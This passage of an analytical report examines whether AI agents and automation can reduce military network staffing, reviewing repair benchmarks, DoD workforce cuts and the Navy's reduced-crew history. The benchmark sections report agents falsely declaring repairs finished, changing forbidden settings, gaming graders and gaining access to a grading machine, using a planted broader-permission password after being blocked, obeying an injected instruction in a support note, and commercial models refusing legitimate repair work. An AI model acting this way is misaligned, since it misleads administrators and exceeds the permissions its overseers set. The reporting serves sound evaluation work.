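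Tests of actual repair on a running system are therefore more informative. Clark and colleagues gave agents 90 such problems. They criticised earlier tests as too easy to pass by accident, noting that a program that just kept restarting components could clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing anything. In their test, an agent succeeded only if it correctly explained the fault and repaired it.

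Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, set a stricter standard for the repair itself. They tested ten AI models on 20 tasks, with 3,000 trials in total. After the agent said it had finished, they kept customers' requests coming, restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had stayed within its permitted scope. They did not grade the diagnosis.

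| Source and date | AI model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha et al., 2025 | Leading models of the time | Resolve an incident | 11.4% |
| tokenfeed, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Identify the cause | 47% |
| | GPT-5.5 | | 46% |
| | Qwen3.7 Max | | 42% |
| Clark and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Diagnose and repair | 60.7% |
| | GPT-5.4 | | 53.3% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | | 27.4% |
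| Fu and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Repair durably and within limits | 59% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | | 54% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | | 39% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 37% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | | 36% |
| | GLM-5.3 | | 31% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | | 28% |
| | Grok 4.7 | | 26% |
| | Muse Spark 1.3 | | 26% |

The rates come from different tasks with different pass marks, so the table does not measure progress from one test to the next. Clark and colleagues provide better evidence of progress because they reused 34 problems from ITBench and a similar test, AIOpsLab. Their best agent repaired 83.3 per cent of these problems. It both diagnosed and repaired 63.7 per cent of them, but only 17.9 per cent of 13 new problems, which included hardware faults and several failures at once.

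The best agents in Fu and colleagues' test usually identified the right repair. Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes of the hour allowed, and in 55 per cent of the trials with usable records they carried out every step of the reference solution. Yet 41 per cent of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent reported that the job was finished before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by making another change after it had already fixed the fault. Checking the result is the hardest part of the loop, and it was also the problem with the slow server.

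Fu and colleagues found that increasing the models' reasoning effort helped little. From the lowest setting to the highest, the average success rate rose from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, while the cost of a trial more than doubled. GPT-6 Astra reached about 64 per cent at its best setting, and its trials cost an average of $3.28 across all settings. That is cheap compared with an administrator's time, but a force that relies on the agent must still keep someone available for the tasks it fails.

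These figures are approximate because Fu and colleagues count 1,948 failures in 3,000 trials, a success rate of 35 per cent, but their results by model average 38 per cent. The project, led by the company Abundant AI, has only 20 tasks, and 13 of them use one application, so a few unusual tasks could change the ranking. Small samples are common in this field. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on only 12 tasks in *InfraBench*, and plan to expand it to between 40 and 60 tasks.

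### When faults overlap

In all the tests above, the agent is told that something is wrong and is given one problem at a time, though that problem may involve several faults. On a real watch, the agent would have to notice problems itself and deal with several at once. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these conditions in *SRE-Marathon*. They injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour and watched it for another half-hour. About six faults were active at a time, and the agent could check the system every two minutes.

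The results were far worse. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults while they were active, and the one that reached that rate was a runbook, a set of fixed rules with no AI model. The runbook also came second of the ten methods in the overall score, which counts grouping alerts and locating faults as well as repairs. The top scorer used fixed rules to group alerts and a single call to an AI model to produce the diagnosis and repair plan. Coding agents that had to work everything out themselves did worse.

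Tian and colleagues made the test deliberately severe. They removed each fault after only 4 to 12 minutes, so an agent that needed 15 minutes got no credit for a repair. They also used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a stronger one might well have done better. In shorter runs with only five faults, one agent handled 16.7 per cent of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full-length runs. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, but the pattern is worrying for a military network, where an attack or a power failure is likely to cause many faults at once.

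Companies report better results from agents in daily use, although these agents have an easier task. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* describes one that cut diagnosis time by 77.3 per cent over six months, and another that assisted in more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8 per cent. Both reported gains are in diagnosis, where an agent that shortens engineers' search can be valuable even if it is too inaccurate to work alone.

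### Harmful actions

A success rate doesn't show how an agent failed. If the agent changed the wrong setting instead of giving up, the administrator has a second fault to fix as well as the original one.

In 448 of Fu and colleagues' 3,000 trials, or about 15 per cent, the agent failed after changing a setting that the task did not allow it to change. Where the setting was recorded, more than half of these changes affected a different part of the system from the one with the fault, and 51 affected protected database settings. In an overlapping count, 782 repairs worked when the agent declared success but failed after a restart or when the trigger recurred. An administrator who looked only at the agent's report would wrongly believe that these repairs had lasted.

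Some agents also tried to pass the test instead of repairing the fault, for example by restoring the system temporarily to satisfy the checks. In an earlier version of one task, an agent gained the ability to run its own commands on the machine that graded it. It is uncertain how often such behaviour occurred, because Fu and colleagues used an AI model to judge this and report that different judges often disagreed.

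Tian and colleagues measured harm to users by comparing each run with one in which nobody acted. Four methods increased the amount of failed or slow service by 24 to 51 per cent when they used Kimi K2.5, but reduced it when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. Small differences mean little, because one method that appears to have made no changes still scored 7 per cent better than inaction in one set of runs. An increase of around 50 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. None of the agents tried an action on the forbidden list, such as deleting the whole application, but up to 35 per cent of one agent's actions fell outside the part of the system that the incident affected.

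Vague instructions make agents more likely to exceed their authority. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on harmless but incomplete instructions, like those a busy administrator might give. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, according to Fu and colleagues' summary.

Comparisons between agents and people matter most for staffing, but few of these tests make them. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does, using 106 faults created on running databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent, according to Fu and colleagues' summary. The systems had one attempt per scenario, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

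The harm an AI agent's mistake causes also depends on the database and its backups. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, who develop a database tool themselves, ran 9,468 trials with six small AI models on nine database systems for *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026). With default settings, the share of trials that permanently destroyed protected data ranged from zero on one database, which takes a snapshot before large deletions, to 15 per cent on two others. More than half of the losses involved only a backup copy. In a separate test with scripted mistakes on four databases, the vendors' minimum backup arrangements recovered all the protected data.

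Kaya and colleagues also restricted the agents' permissions, which prevented some kinds of damage but not others. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, an agent found and used a password with broader permissions that the researchers had planted in the data, mostly after the database rejected a command. In at least a fifth of the trials in which an agent caused damage, it left no usable report of what it had done, usually because it reached its step limit first. A supervisor who relied on the agent's report would therefore have missed some damage. The database's log and an independent backup are better safeguards.

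### What the tests leave out

Almost all the recent tests use modern open-source software on ordinary commercial machines. Much military equipment is older, and some is attached to radios, radars or ships' engines. The nearest evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who simulated a failing disk. Two agents each tried three times to find the cause, but they blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. An administrator on a ship would probably suspect the hardware early, having seen it fail before.

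Poor links are another difficulty, because the strongest AI models run in their providers' data centres. Fu and colleagues blocked their agents' general internet access but kept the connection to the AI model open. An average trial processed four million tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. A forward base with an intermittent satellite link could not rely on that connection, especially when the fault was in the link itself. It would need a model small enough to run on its own equipment. Kaya and colleagues used models of roughly this kind, and on three of the nine database systems these completed only 8 to 26 per cent of ordinary tasks with default settings. Clark and colleagues still hope to add sites at the edge of a network, among other conditions.

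Classified networks also cut agents off from outside documentation and software downloads. Much of the software in the tests is public, so the models may have seen its code and manuals in training, but they are much less likely to know a system whose manuals are secret. Commercial models can also refuse legitimate repair work, as Fu and colleagues sometimes found when a model's security safeguards blocked it. Repeating the request usually worked, but they counted the trial as a failure after three unsuccessful retries.

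The most serious omission from the 2026 tests of live repair is an enemy who can react to what the agent does. ClearView and the systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge faced opponents, but the faults in these tests do not react. Kaya and colleagues planted an instruction in a customer-support note to see whether agents would obey it. On four of the databases, such instructions led to between a third and slightly more than half of the losses of original data that occurred despite restricted permissions. An attacker who can write to a log or message that the agent reads may therefore be able to direct its repairs.

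Even a system that uses only repairs prepared in advance can be manipulated. If an enemy learns that the server at the forward base rolls back its latest update when service slows, he can flood it with requests soon after a security patch so that the system removes the patch.

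## When does less work mean fewer posts?

Even if a self-managing system takes over most of the routine work on a network, the force may be unable to cut any posts, because many administrators are there to guarantee that someone is available, however little there is to do. The number of posts it can cut depends largely on when the remaining work arrives and how many people shared the work the system took over.

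### The arithmetic of a watch

A round-the-clock watch covers 8,760 hours a year. If each person works, for illustration, 1,700 hours a year after leave, illness and training, one watch needs about 5.2 people. A force whose people work longer hours needs fewer of them.

A network centre that keeps four watches therefore needs about 21 people. If automation does 75 per cent of its routine work and one person at a time can handle the rest, the centre needs only one watch, or about 5 people. But it may keep four watches to cope with its worst nights. If an attack or a power failure still takes three people to handle, the centre needs three watches, or about 15 people, and the same automation saves about 5 posts instead of 15.

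Emergencies are also where automation has done worst. Its very poor results on the *SRE-Marathon* test, in which faults overlapped, suggest that it would help the people on watch least in the emergencies that determine how many of them the centre needs.

The centre could keep one full watch instead of three and have other administrators on call at home. They would work ordinary days and come in when something serious happened, so the centre would need far fewer people. Each emergency would begin with a delay of perhaps an hour, which might be acceptable at a supply depot but probably not at an air-defence headquarters. The commander could have made this choice before the automation arrived, so the whole saving should not be attributed to the software.

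Automation also creates work, because someone has to supervise the system, test each new version and fix failures. The table assumes that the people on watch supervise the system and that three more people, working office hours, test and maintain it.

| Watches kept | People needed for the watches | Total with three maintainers | Change from the original 21 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.6 | 23.6 | 3 more |
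| 3 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 2 fewer |
| 2 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 7 fewer |
| 1 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 12 fewer |

If the centre keeps three watches, the maintainers use up more than half of the saving in posts. If supervising the software during an emergency needs a separate watch, the centre needs about 24 people, which is more than it started with. However, a large force can share maintainers between centres. Three maintainers who look after the same software at ten centres add less than a third of a post to each.

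Reducing the work at a site with only one watch saves no posts unless someone elsewhere can cover for it, because otherwise someone must still be there. Four such sites need about 21 people in total, but about 5 are enough if one remote watch can look after all four. The saving then comes from merging the watches. Automation may make the merger practical, but automating each site separately saves no posts.

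### Hours spread across many people

Posts are easier to cut when the work saved is office work, since nobody has to be present at night. If ten clerks do nothing but copy records between systems and software does 30 per cent of the copying, seven clerks can do the rest. If a hundred people in different offices each spend an hour a day on copying, the software saves more hours in total, but each person still has most of their work to do.

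The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the US forces, has automated a lot of this kind of work. In May 2020 its chief information officer, George Duchak, said that 82 bots, scripts that repeated clerical steps, had saved more than 200,000 labour-hours, four times the original estimate, according to FedScoop's *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs*. The agency had launched the bots over about a year. At 1,700 hours a person, the saving equals a year's work by about 118 people, compared with the 20 on the team that built the bots.

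That is an impressive return if the agency's count is right, but Duchak did not claim that 118 posts had been cut. If the hours saved were spread evenly across 1,000 employees, each gained a little under an hour per working day.

*Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026), a newer account from the agency, describes a team in the branch that supports weapons. The team's bots handled more than 75,000 records in 20 uses and saved about 18,000 hours, or roughly 14 minutes a record. The total is about 11 years of one person's work. A procurement analyst told Skelton that employees could now concentrate on analysis, problem-solving and customers, so the agency seems to have kept the people and changed what they do.

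Savings of this sort are also easy to overstate. An agency can estimate them by multiplying the number of records by the time a person would have needed for each. But if busy clerks used to skip some of the records, the estimate includes hours that nobody worked. The bots still improved the service, but they freed less time than estimated.

### What the reported savings measure

The figures closest to administrators' work come from DISA, which is building DODNet, a shared network for the defence agencies. Ferris (2025), in *DISA transforms DODNet operations to drive efficiency*, reports that after DISA automated the management of network addresses, related trouble tickets fell by 65 per cent. Users are unlikely to have given up reporting faults, because Ferris also reports a 92 per cent satisfaction score for early 2025.

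The reduction applies only to "related" tickets. Ferris does not give the number of these tickets before the change or their share of the total. If one ticket in ten concerned network addresses, the help desk's total load fell by only 6.5 per cent.

Ferris also credits a library of automated procedures with cutting repetitive tasks and IT workload by "up to 40%", which is the largest reduction rather than the average. A monitoring platform helped to lower operating and maintenance costs by 20 to 30%, partly through better management of cloud resources, so some of the savings may have come from renting fewer computers. Ferris works in the DISA directorate concerned and cites no outside check of these figures. She does not mention DISA removing any posts.

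In November 2026 Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an AI agent had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. His team had built the agent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, while working with soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Hetrick was therefore describing his own team's tool, and he did not claim that the division needed fewer soldiers.

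It is also unclear how often the division runs this workflow, or whether the 100 hours were labour or elapsed time. If they were labour, each run saves 85 hours, and the division would have to run it 20 times a year to free one person. Hetrick's team also built a tool that cut the time needed to shorten an incident report for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Freeing one person that way would take about 5,500 reports a year, or 15 a day. Hetrick valued the tool because it gave officials more time to coordinate their response, which could matter a great deal in an emergency even if the staff stayed the same size.

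### Why a defender's workload might not shrink

Brian Hermann, who runs DISA's acquisition of cyber systems, told a conference in June 2026 that he had always favoured automating "75 to 80%" of what a defensive cyber operator does each day. But he also said that DISA would need "at least all the people that we have right now", MeriTalk reported.

The 75 to 80 per cent figure is Hermann's opinion of how much DISA should automate, not a measurement. MeriTalk paraphrases it as a share of routine work, but in his own words it is a share of everything an operator does in a day. If half of an operator's day is routine, automating 75 per cent of the routine part saves only 37.5 per cent of the day.

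As Hermann words them, his two estimates are consistent only if the remaining work grows a great deal. If automation did 75 per cent of the present work of a team of 100 defenders, 25 people could do the rest. The team would still need all 100 only if that remaining work quadrupled.

Other security work may take up the time that automation saves. Hermann pointed out that adversaries now use AI too, and he wants operators to spend their time on the "higher-end fight". Some of this extra demand may already exist, because a team that spends most of its day on routine alerts has probably neglected searches for hidden intruders. The Pentagon's many cyber vacancies also suggest unmet demand, although some of those posts may exist to do the work that Hermann wants to automate.

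Managers also have an interest in keeping their staff, and Hermann gave no estimate of how much advanced work there is. But his forecast is more credible than a promise to cut posts in proportion to the work automated, because he allows for the enemy's response. If both sides automate, the number of attacks each defender faces can rise as fast as the number the software stops.

DISA could test the forecast by recording how its operators spend the hours they gain. If they used the time to find intruders that nobody had been looking for, DISA would have a strong reason to keep the operators.

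### Agents and the people who look after them

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for jobs its people do, such as data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt' in the DOD network* (2026), the task force's eight to ten or so members took about 45 days to produce agents that imitated human workflows. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" working on the Pentagon's network every day.

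The labour involved includes people who check the agents' work, as well as the ten people building 17 such elements. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that every machine team checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work and decides whether to retrain it. MeriTalk (2026) quoted him as saying that all the work still had "a human in the loop". Eubank did not say how many people do this checking or how many hours they spend on it. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the agents save labour, or how much.

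The agents also need people to train and supervise them. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how they are trained in a work role to the same standard as soldiers, with a job qualification record. A human monitors them on missions, and they get more training when they make a mistake. The command's human staff need training too, and in August the command was planning an event to teach them what AI can and cannot do.

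Money is another limit. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command had purposely avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their per-token prices, and that it would never have enough computing power. A force that spends less on salaries but more on computing may still gain, but no one could tell from the number of posts alone.

Eubank said that creating and training agents was the best way to "augment" the workforce, and his command has told its people that AI will not replace them. The command wants to map out a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents, which would give it another team without a full set of new posts. Counting posts before and after would not confirm that saving, because it depends on whether the Army would otherwise have created the extra team.

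The Defense Logistics Agency has also moved from scripts to AI agents. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 agentic bots were already running autonomously there in September. According to *DLA's Adarryl Roberts Discusses AI/ML in Agency's Digital Transformation* (Collins, 2026), when Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, discussed the idea in March, he described AI assistants that would add to what employees do each day. His description differs from the name "digital employees", which suggests that each bot fills a post.

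The agency's older figures show that automation saves different amounts of work in different cases, so 200 digital employees cannot be converted into a number of human ones. The 82 bots of 2020 each saved the equivalent of about 1.4 people's annual work, while the weapons support team's automation saved only about half a person's annual work for each use.

Across the Pentagon, staff have built far more agents for themselves. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, puts the total at over 100,000, with about 25,000 sessions a day. That is about one session per agent every four days, so many of them probably do very little. They may still need attention when a data source or a rule changes. If each agent took one hour of someone's time a year, the total would equal the work of about 59 full-time people. Most of that work would fall on the employees who made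 the agents, and staffing tables would not record it.

Some of the offices that should check such systems are short of staff. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), a second-hand account of a Government Accountability Office audit. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the division's parent office was being restructured.

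In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office that oversees operational testing of weapon systems to cut its workforce (GAO, 2026). That office matters more for the self-managing systems built into ships and aircraft than for software on an office network. But a force that automates quickly needs more testing, so savings that come partly from cutting testers may not last.

### Simplifying before automating

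The Pentagon's best opportunity to merge watches and help desks is DODNet, which replaces the separate networks of the defence agencies with one that DISA manages. In the two years to December 2026, DISA moved more than 900 sites to it, and by then was adding about 40 a month, according to MeriTalk. The network had more than 34,000 users at the unclassified level and about 10,000 at the secret level. Roughly 15 other common-use networks had yet to be merged.

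In March Stanton had told the Senate that DODNet had over 40,000 users at more than 300 sites. The number of sites therefore tripled in less than nine months while the number of users hardly changed. Either the new sites were very small or DISA changed how it counts. If they were small, consolidation should help most at sites like these, since a local administrator may have been there mainly in case something went wrong.

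DISA has not published the number of administrators at these sites before and after they moved. Sites may well need more administrators during a move, because some have to keep the old network running while others set up the new one. DISA expects ten agencies to be fully operational on DODNet in fiscal 2027 and six more to finish moving their infrastructure that year. It also plans to start moving the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. A count taken in 2027 could therefore be too early to show a saving.

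Ryan McArthur, a senior official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, thinks simplification has to come before automation. "Automation is great, but I can't automate chaos," he said in December 2026. He complained about having to make decisions from three-month-old spreadsheets, and about the several separate systems that the Pentagon and the services use to control access.

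The problem McArthur complains about directly affects staffing. Suppose DISA wants software to create accounts for new arrivals. If five systems control access, engineers must connect the software to all five, test it on each and update it whenever one changes. With a single system, they have only one connection to build, test and maintain. If the software works from a three-month-old list of equipment, it will try to configure machines that have been removed and miss new ones, and an administrator will have to fix the errors.

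The Defense Logistics Agency's team, working on a much smaller scale, came to a similar conclusion. An analyst told Skelton that people must define a process well and follow it consistently before they can automate it. The team sometimes improved a process before building a bot for it. In such cases, part of the time saved comes from dropping unnecessary steps, which the agency could have done without software.

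The number of people needed to staff a watch could be calculated the same way at a British, NATO or Chinese headquarters, using a different figure for annual working hours. The reported savings do not transfer as easily, because they come from American agencies with their own employment rules and an unusual number of separate networks to merge.

### Cutting posts first

A force can run the automation alongside its full staff, wait until the system has been through some real emergencies, and then abolish the posts it no longer needs. The officials in charge of the programmes described above have not reported completing this process. A force can also remove the posts first and expect automation to make up the difference, as forces did with ships' crews. The Pentagon's civilian cuts of 2025 look much more like this second approach.

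Within weeks of Pete Hegseth becoming defence secretary in January 2025, officials announced plans to cut the Pentagon's civilian workforce of about 760,000 by 5 to 8 per cent, according to Government Executive (2025). On 28 February Hegseth froze hiring, so managers needed his approval to fill a vacant civilian post, according to *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026).

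Automation appeared a month later in Hegseth's memorandum of 28 March, *Initiating the Workforce Acceleration & Recapitalization Initiative* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wrote that the department could merge duplicate functions, reject excessive bureaucracy and "automate routine tasks", particularly at headquarters. He expected this to leave fewer civilian positions overall.

In the same memorandum he opened a deferred resignation programme that let employees give up their jobs and keep their pay for some months. He wanted as many people as possible to take part, with few exemptions. He gave senior leaders until 11 April, two weeks later, to propose new organisation charts. That was too little time to install new software, let alone find out which posts it made unnecessary.

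Hegseth also wrote that the exercise was "not about a target number of layoffs". This can largely be reconciled with the 5 to 8 per cent target, because he hoped to reach it mainly through people leaving by choice.

Hegseth's deputy, Steve Feinberg, issued more detailed guidance on 7 April, the Department of Defense's *Workforce Acceleration & Recapitalization Initiative Organizational Review* (2025). He told leaders to ask of every role whether they would create it if war began the next day. He also told them to merge help desks that existed at several levels, which could produce real savings for the reasons given above, and to use automation and AI to increase what civilian staff could achieve. The use of automation to support existing staff is closer to redeployment than Hegseth's memorandum was. But Feinberg listed outsourcing as another option for posts that did not directly serve the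 mission, so a post cut under this guidance may have been outsourced rather than automated.

By the end of 2025 the department had lost over 78,000 civilian employees, about 10 per cent, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that the department had approved about 53,200 deferred resignations and hired about 59,500 fewer people than in recent years. These figures add up to more than the total loss, probably because some of those who resigned would have left that year anyway.

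A resignation programme removes whoever wants to leave, and a hiring freeze removes whichever posts fall vacant, so neither selects the posts that software can take over. Suppose an office has 20 administrators, and automation could replace the five who reset passwords and create accounts. If the five who maintain the backups resign instead, the office has made its planned cut but has nobody left to do that work. It can retrain the five who handle passwords and accounts, but that takes time, and the automation doesn't shorten the training.

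Before cutting planned civilian staffing, the US defence secretary must by law analyse the effects on seven elements, including workload and readiness. GAO examined 14 parts of the department and found that 11 had done some analysis of the cuts they planned in fiscal 2023 to 2025, though not consistently. Officials told GAO that the department had never issued guidance on how or when to do this analysis. They said the 2025 cuts had brought some benefits from reorganisation but had also strained capacity. GAO found that the department had no plan to collect lessons from those cuts, though the department agreed that it should. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) describes the cuts as made with little regard for their effects.

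The evidence does not prove that automation was the main reason for the cuts. Hegseth listed it as one of several ways to cut posts, and the administration wanted a smaller civilian workforce anyway. The figures also cover the whole civilian workforce, while cyber jobs were exempt from the hiring freeze, so system administrators may have lost fewer colleagues than clerks did. The evidence does show that the department did not first automate the work of 78,000 people and then let them go.

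The order of events is clearer at a civilian agency. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, lost 1,052 employees, or 35 per cent, between the end of 2024 and March 2026. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 then called for more AI and newer IT systems to help offset the losses, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* (2026). After employees leave, an agency can no longer run the software alongside them to check whether the software does the job as well.

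### Redeploy or reduce

American officials have taken two positions on what automation is for. Hegseth expected fewer civilian posts, and GAO found further reductions planned in the department's budget request for fiscal 2026. Hermann, Eubank and Stanton, who run or defend networks, all want to move people to harder work.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is closer to the second group. She wants to use the department's skilled people "in a much more effective way", according to *'We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,' Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026). She has also been recruiting, and MeriTalk's *DOD Cyber Apprenticeship Program Draws 70,000 Inquiries Ahead of Launch* reports that her department's 12-month paid cyber apprenticeship attracted more than 70,000 inquiries before it opened.

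Both positions can be sincere, because they concern different people. A department can want fewer clerks at headquarters and more cyber defenders, and automation might help with both. But an agency can't use the same saved hours for both. If it abolishes a post because software has taken over its routine tasks, the person who held it is no longer available for the higher-end fight.

DISA has had to follow both policies. The 10 per cent cut that Stanton announced in 2025 would remove about 2,000 people. The following March he told the Senate that one recruiting event had put the agency on track to hire 32 people for critical cybersecurity positions within three weeks.

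## What happened when forces cut crews in the expectation that automation would do the work?

The US Navy has been removing sailors from its warships since the 1990s, partly because it expected computers to take over their work. The Pentagon also expected the F-35 fighter's logistics software to reduce the number of people needed to support the aircraft. Both cases are rough natural experiments. The forces changed their staffing and auditors recorded what followed, but training, spare parts and deployments changed in the same years.

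### Smart Ship

In the mid-1990s the Navy chose the cruiser USS Yorktown for a trial it called Smart Ship. Engineers installed a network of ordinary PCs that let a few sailors steer the ship, control its engines and monitor its machinery. The Navy also began keeping a small core watch and calling on other sailors only when needed. It cut the crew by about a tenth and estimated the saving at $2.8 million a year.

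On 21 September 1997, off the coast of Virginia, someone aboard Yorktown entered a zero in a database field. A program tried to divide by it, and the resulting error brought down the network, so the crew lost control of the engines. The ship had no propulsion for about two and three-quarter hours. Navy officials denied an early report that it had needed a tow.

A simple check that rejected the zero would have prevented the failure. More sailors would not have stopped the crash, but they might have helped run the engines by hand. The Navy later installed similar equipment on other cruisers.

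The trial is hard to interpret as evidence about staffing because the reported saving combines the effects of a smaller watch and new computers. A smaller watch needs fewer sailors with or without the computers.

### Cutting the requirement by a fifth

The Navy went further in the next decade with its optimal manning initiative. It began pilot projects on one cruiser and one destroyer in October 2001 and extended the results to both classes in March 2004. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) explains that the Navy hoped to reduce work at sea by using onboard technology more effectively and changing the watches. The Navy stopped posting lookouts on each side of the ship in normal conditions and merged several watch positions into one.

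| Average enlisted sailors per ship | Cruisers, 2001 | Cruisers, 2009 | Destroyers, 2001 | Destroyers, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the Navy's staffing model | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Authorised posts | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Sailors assigned | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |

The required crew fell by about a fifth, but part of that fall was unrelated to automation. In February 2002 the Navy changed the standards its model used to calculate how many sailors a workload required. It lengthened the standard working week from 67 hours to 70 and cut the allowance for lost productivity from 20 per cent to between 2 and 8 per cent.

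Suppose a ship has 10,000 hours of basic work a week. The old standards added 20 per cent to that and divided the total by 67 hours per sailor, which gives 179 sailors. The new ones add 2 to 8 per cent and divide by 70, which gives 146 to 154. The requirement drops by 14 to 19 per cent although the ship has the same amount of work. The Navy also halved a further allowance for preparing for a job and putting things away afterwards.

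The real effect was smaller if the allowances applied to only some kinds of work. But the new standards could still account for a large part of the fall, because it was only 20 or 21 per cent.

Navy officials told GAO that they had changed the standards to reduce the crew requirement to the number of authorised posts. They argued that the old figure was too high, since cruisers and destroyers had always sailed with fewer people than the model required. That is a reasonable ground for doubting the model, but the Navy had not done the analysis its own rules required. Officials cited a study of the working week, but it used data from a single ship and its authors had warned against applying it to other ships.

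The change also made the ships look better staffed. In 2001 the average cruiser had 41 fewer enlisted sailors than the model required. By 2009 the shortfall was only 10, even though the average crew had shrunk by 51 sailors.

### Where the maintenance went

The Navy based crew sizes on the work a ship does at sea. It assumed, without testing this, that there was less work in port. Officers and senior sailors on 11 ships told GAO that work in port was growing. Stricter anti-terrorism rules required more guards, and the Navy had cut the shore workshops that helped with repairs. Crews took over some of the workshops' jobs, even though many sailors were on leave, on courses or lent to other ships while their own was in port.

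The ships therefore took on extra maintenance work from the shore just as they lost sailors. Crews had once prepared for the Navy's five-yearly inspections alone, but by 2010 they needed help from shore units and other ships, which presumably delayed some of their own work to help. Sailors on destroyers also said they could now operate only one station for taking on supplies at sea instead of two. A destroyer therefore spent longer steaming close alongside a supply ship, which is dangerous.

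The remaining sailors worked longer hours. GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) cites a Navy study in which sailors worked up to 20 hours a week more than planned, not counting training and some other duties.

Smaller crews left other work undone. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that maintenance backlogs grew during the Navy's optimal manning period, from 2003 to 2012, and that higher maintenance costs offset the savings on personnel.

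In 2010 the Navy had similarly concluded that the initiative had harmed readiness, and it began to restore crews. After GAO's 2017 review, the Navy reassessed the working week and began to count work in port when calculating crew requirements. The updated calculations raised the required crew by 32 people, or about 10 per cent, for its main destroyer class and by 23 for a class of amphibious transport ships.

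A restored post can still go unfilled. World Ports' *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management* reports that the Navy measures both "fill", the number of people on a ship, and "fit", whether they have the right skills and experience. GAO found these data unreliable, partly because of how the Navy calculates skills. Even a ship with enough people aboard can therefore appear better prepared than it is.

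GAO's 2024 review suggests that the shortage still affects repairs. In its survey, 63 per cent of executive officers, each ship's second-in-command, said that having too few sailors made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult, according to Stancy's *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Manning Shortage is Hurting Underway Maintenance* (2024) reports that the backlog of jobs serious enough to limit a ship's missions rose from about 8,500 to about 9,000 in 2023. However, the survey records opinions, and by then the Navy was struggling to fill its posts, a different problem from having abolished too many.

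### Were the smaller crews to blame?

The Navy cut training in the same years. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers, which included practice on simulators and patrol craft, with computer discs to study on board. Officials estimated the saving at about $50 million a year. Ships' leaders told GAO that people trained by computer needed more teaching when they arrived, and that smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. Each cut made the effects of the other worse, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the harm came from each.

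The evidence on training is mixed. In a one-off test, engineering students on a new curriculum that included computer-based lessons retained more than those taught the old way, but the Navy did not test them again after they joined their ships.

The Navy was also using its ships more heavily. GAO told Congress in 2017 that the Navy had lengthened deployments, shortened training periods and put off maintenance to meet demand. The Navy had doubled the number of ships based overseas since 2006, and the schedules of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan included no dedicated training periods. It had also lent sailors to the Army and Marine Corps to support their operations.

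GAO did not separate the effect of smaller crews from these other causes. Maintenance costs and backlogs kept rising for most classes of ship after the Navy began to restore crews, which is weak evidence that the crew cuts were not the main cause. It is weak because the Navy restored the crews only partly, and repairs that sailors put off for years can cost far more than prompt ones.

Inspection results suggest that the condition of ships may have declined. Inspectors judged one of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat between 2003 and 2007, and six of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO thought the numbers too small to establish a trend. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance, but it appears only if one groups the years after seeing the results. The ships were also ageing. Crews received outside help before inspections, which would have hidden part of any decline. GAO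 found no trend in serious accidents up to 2009.

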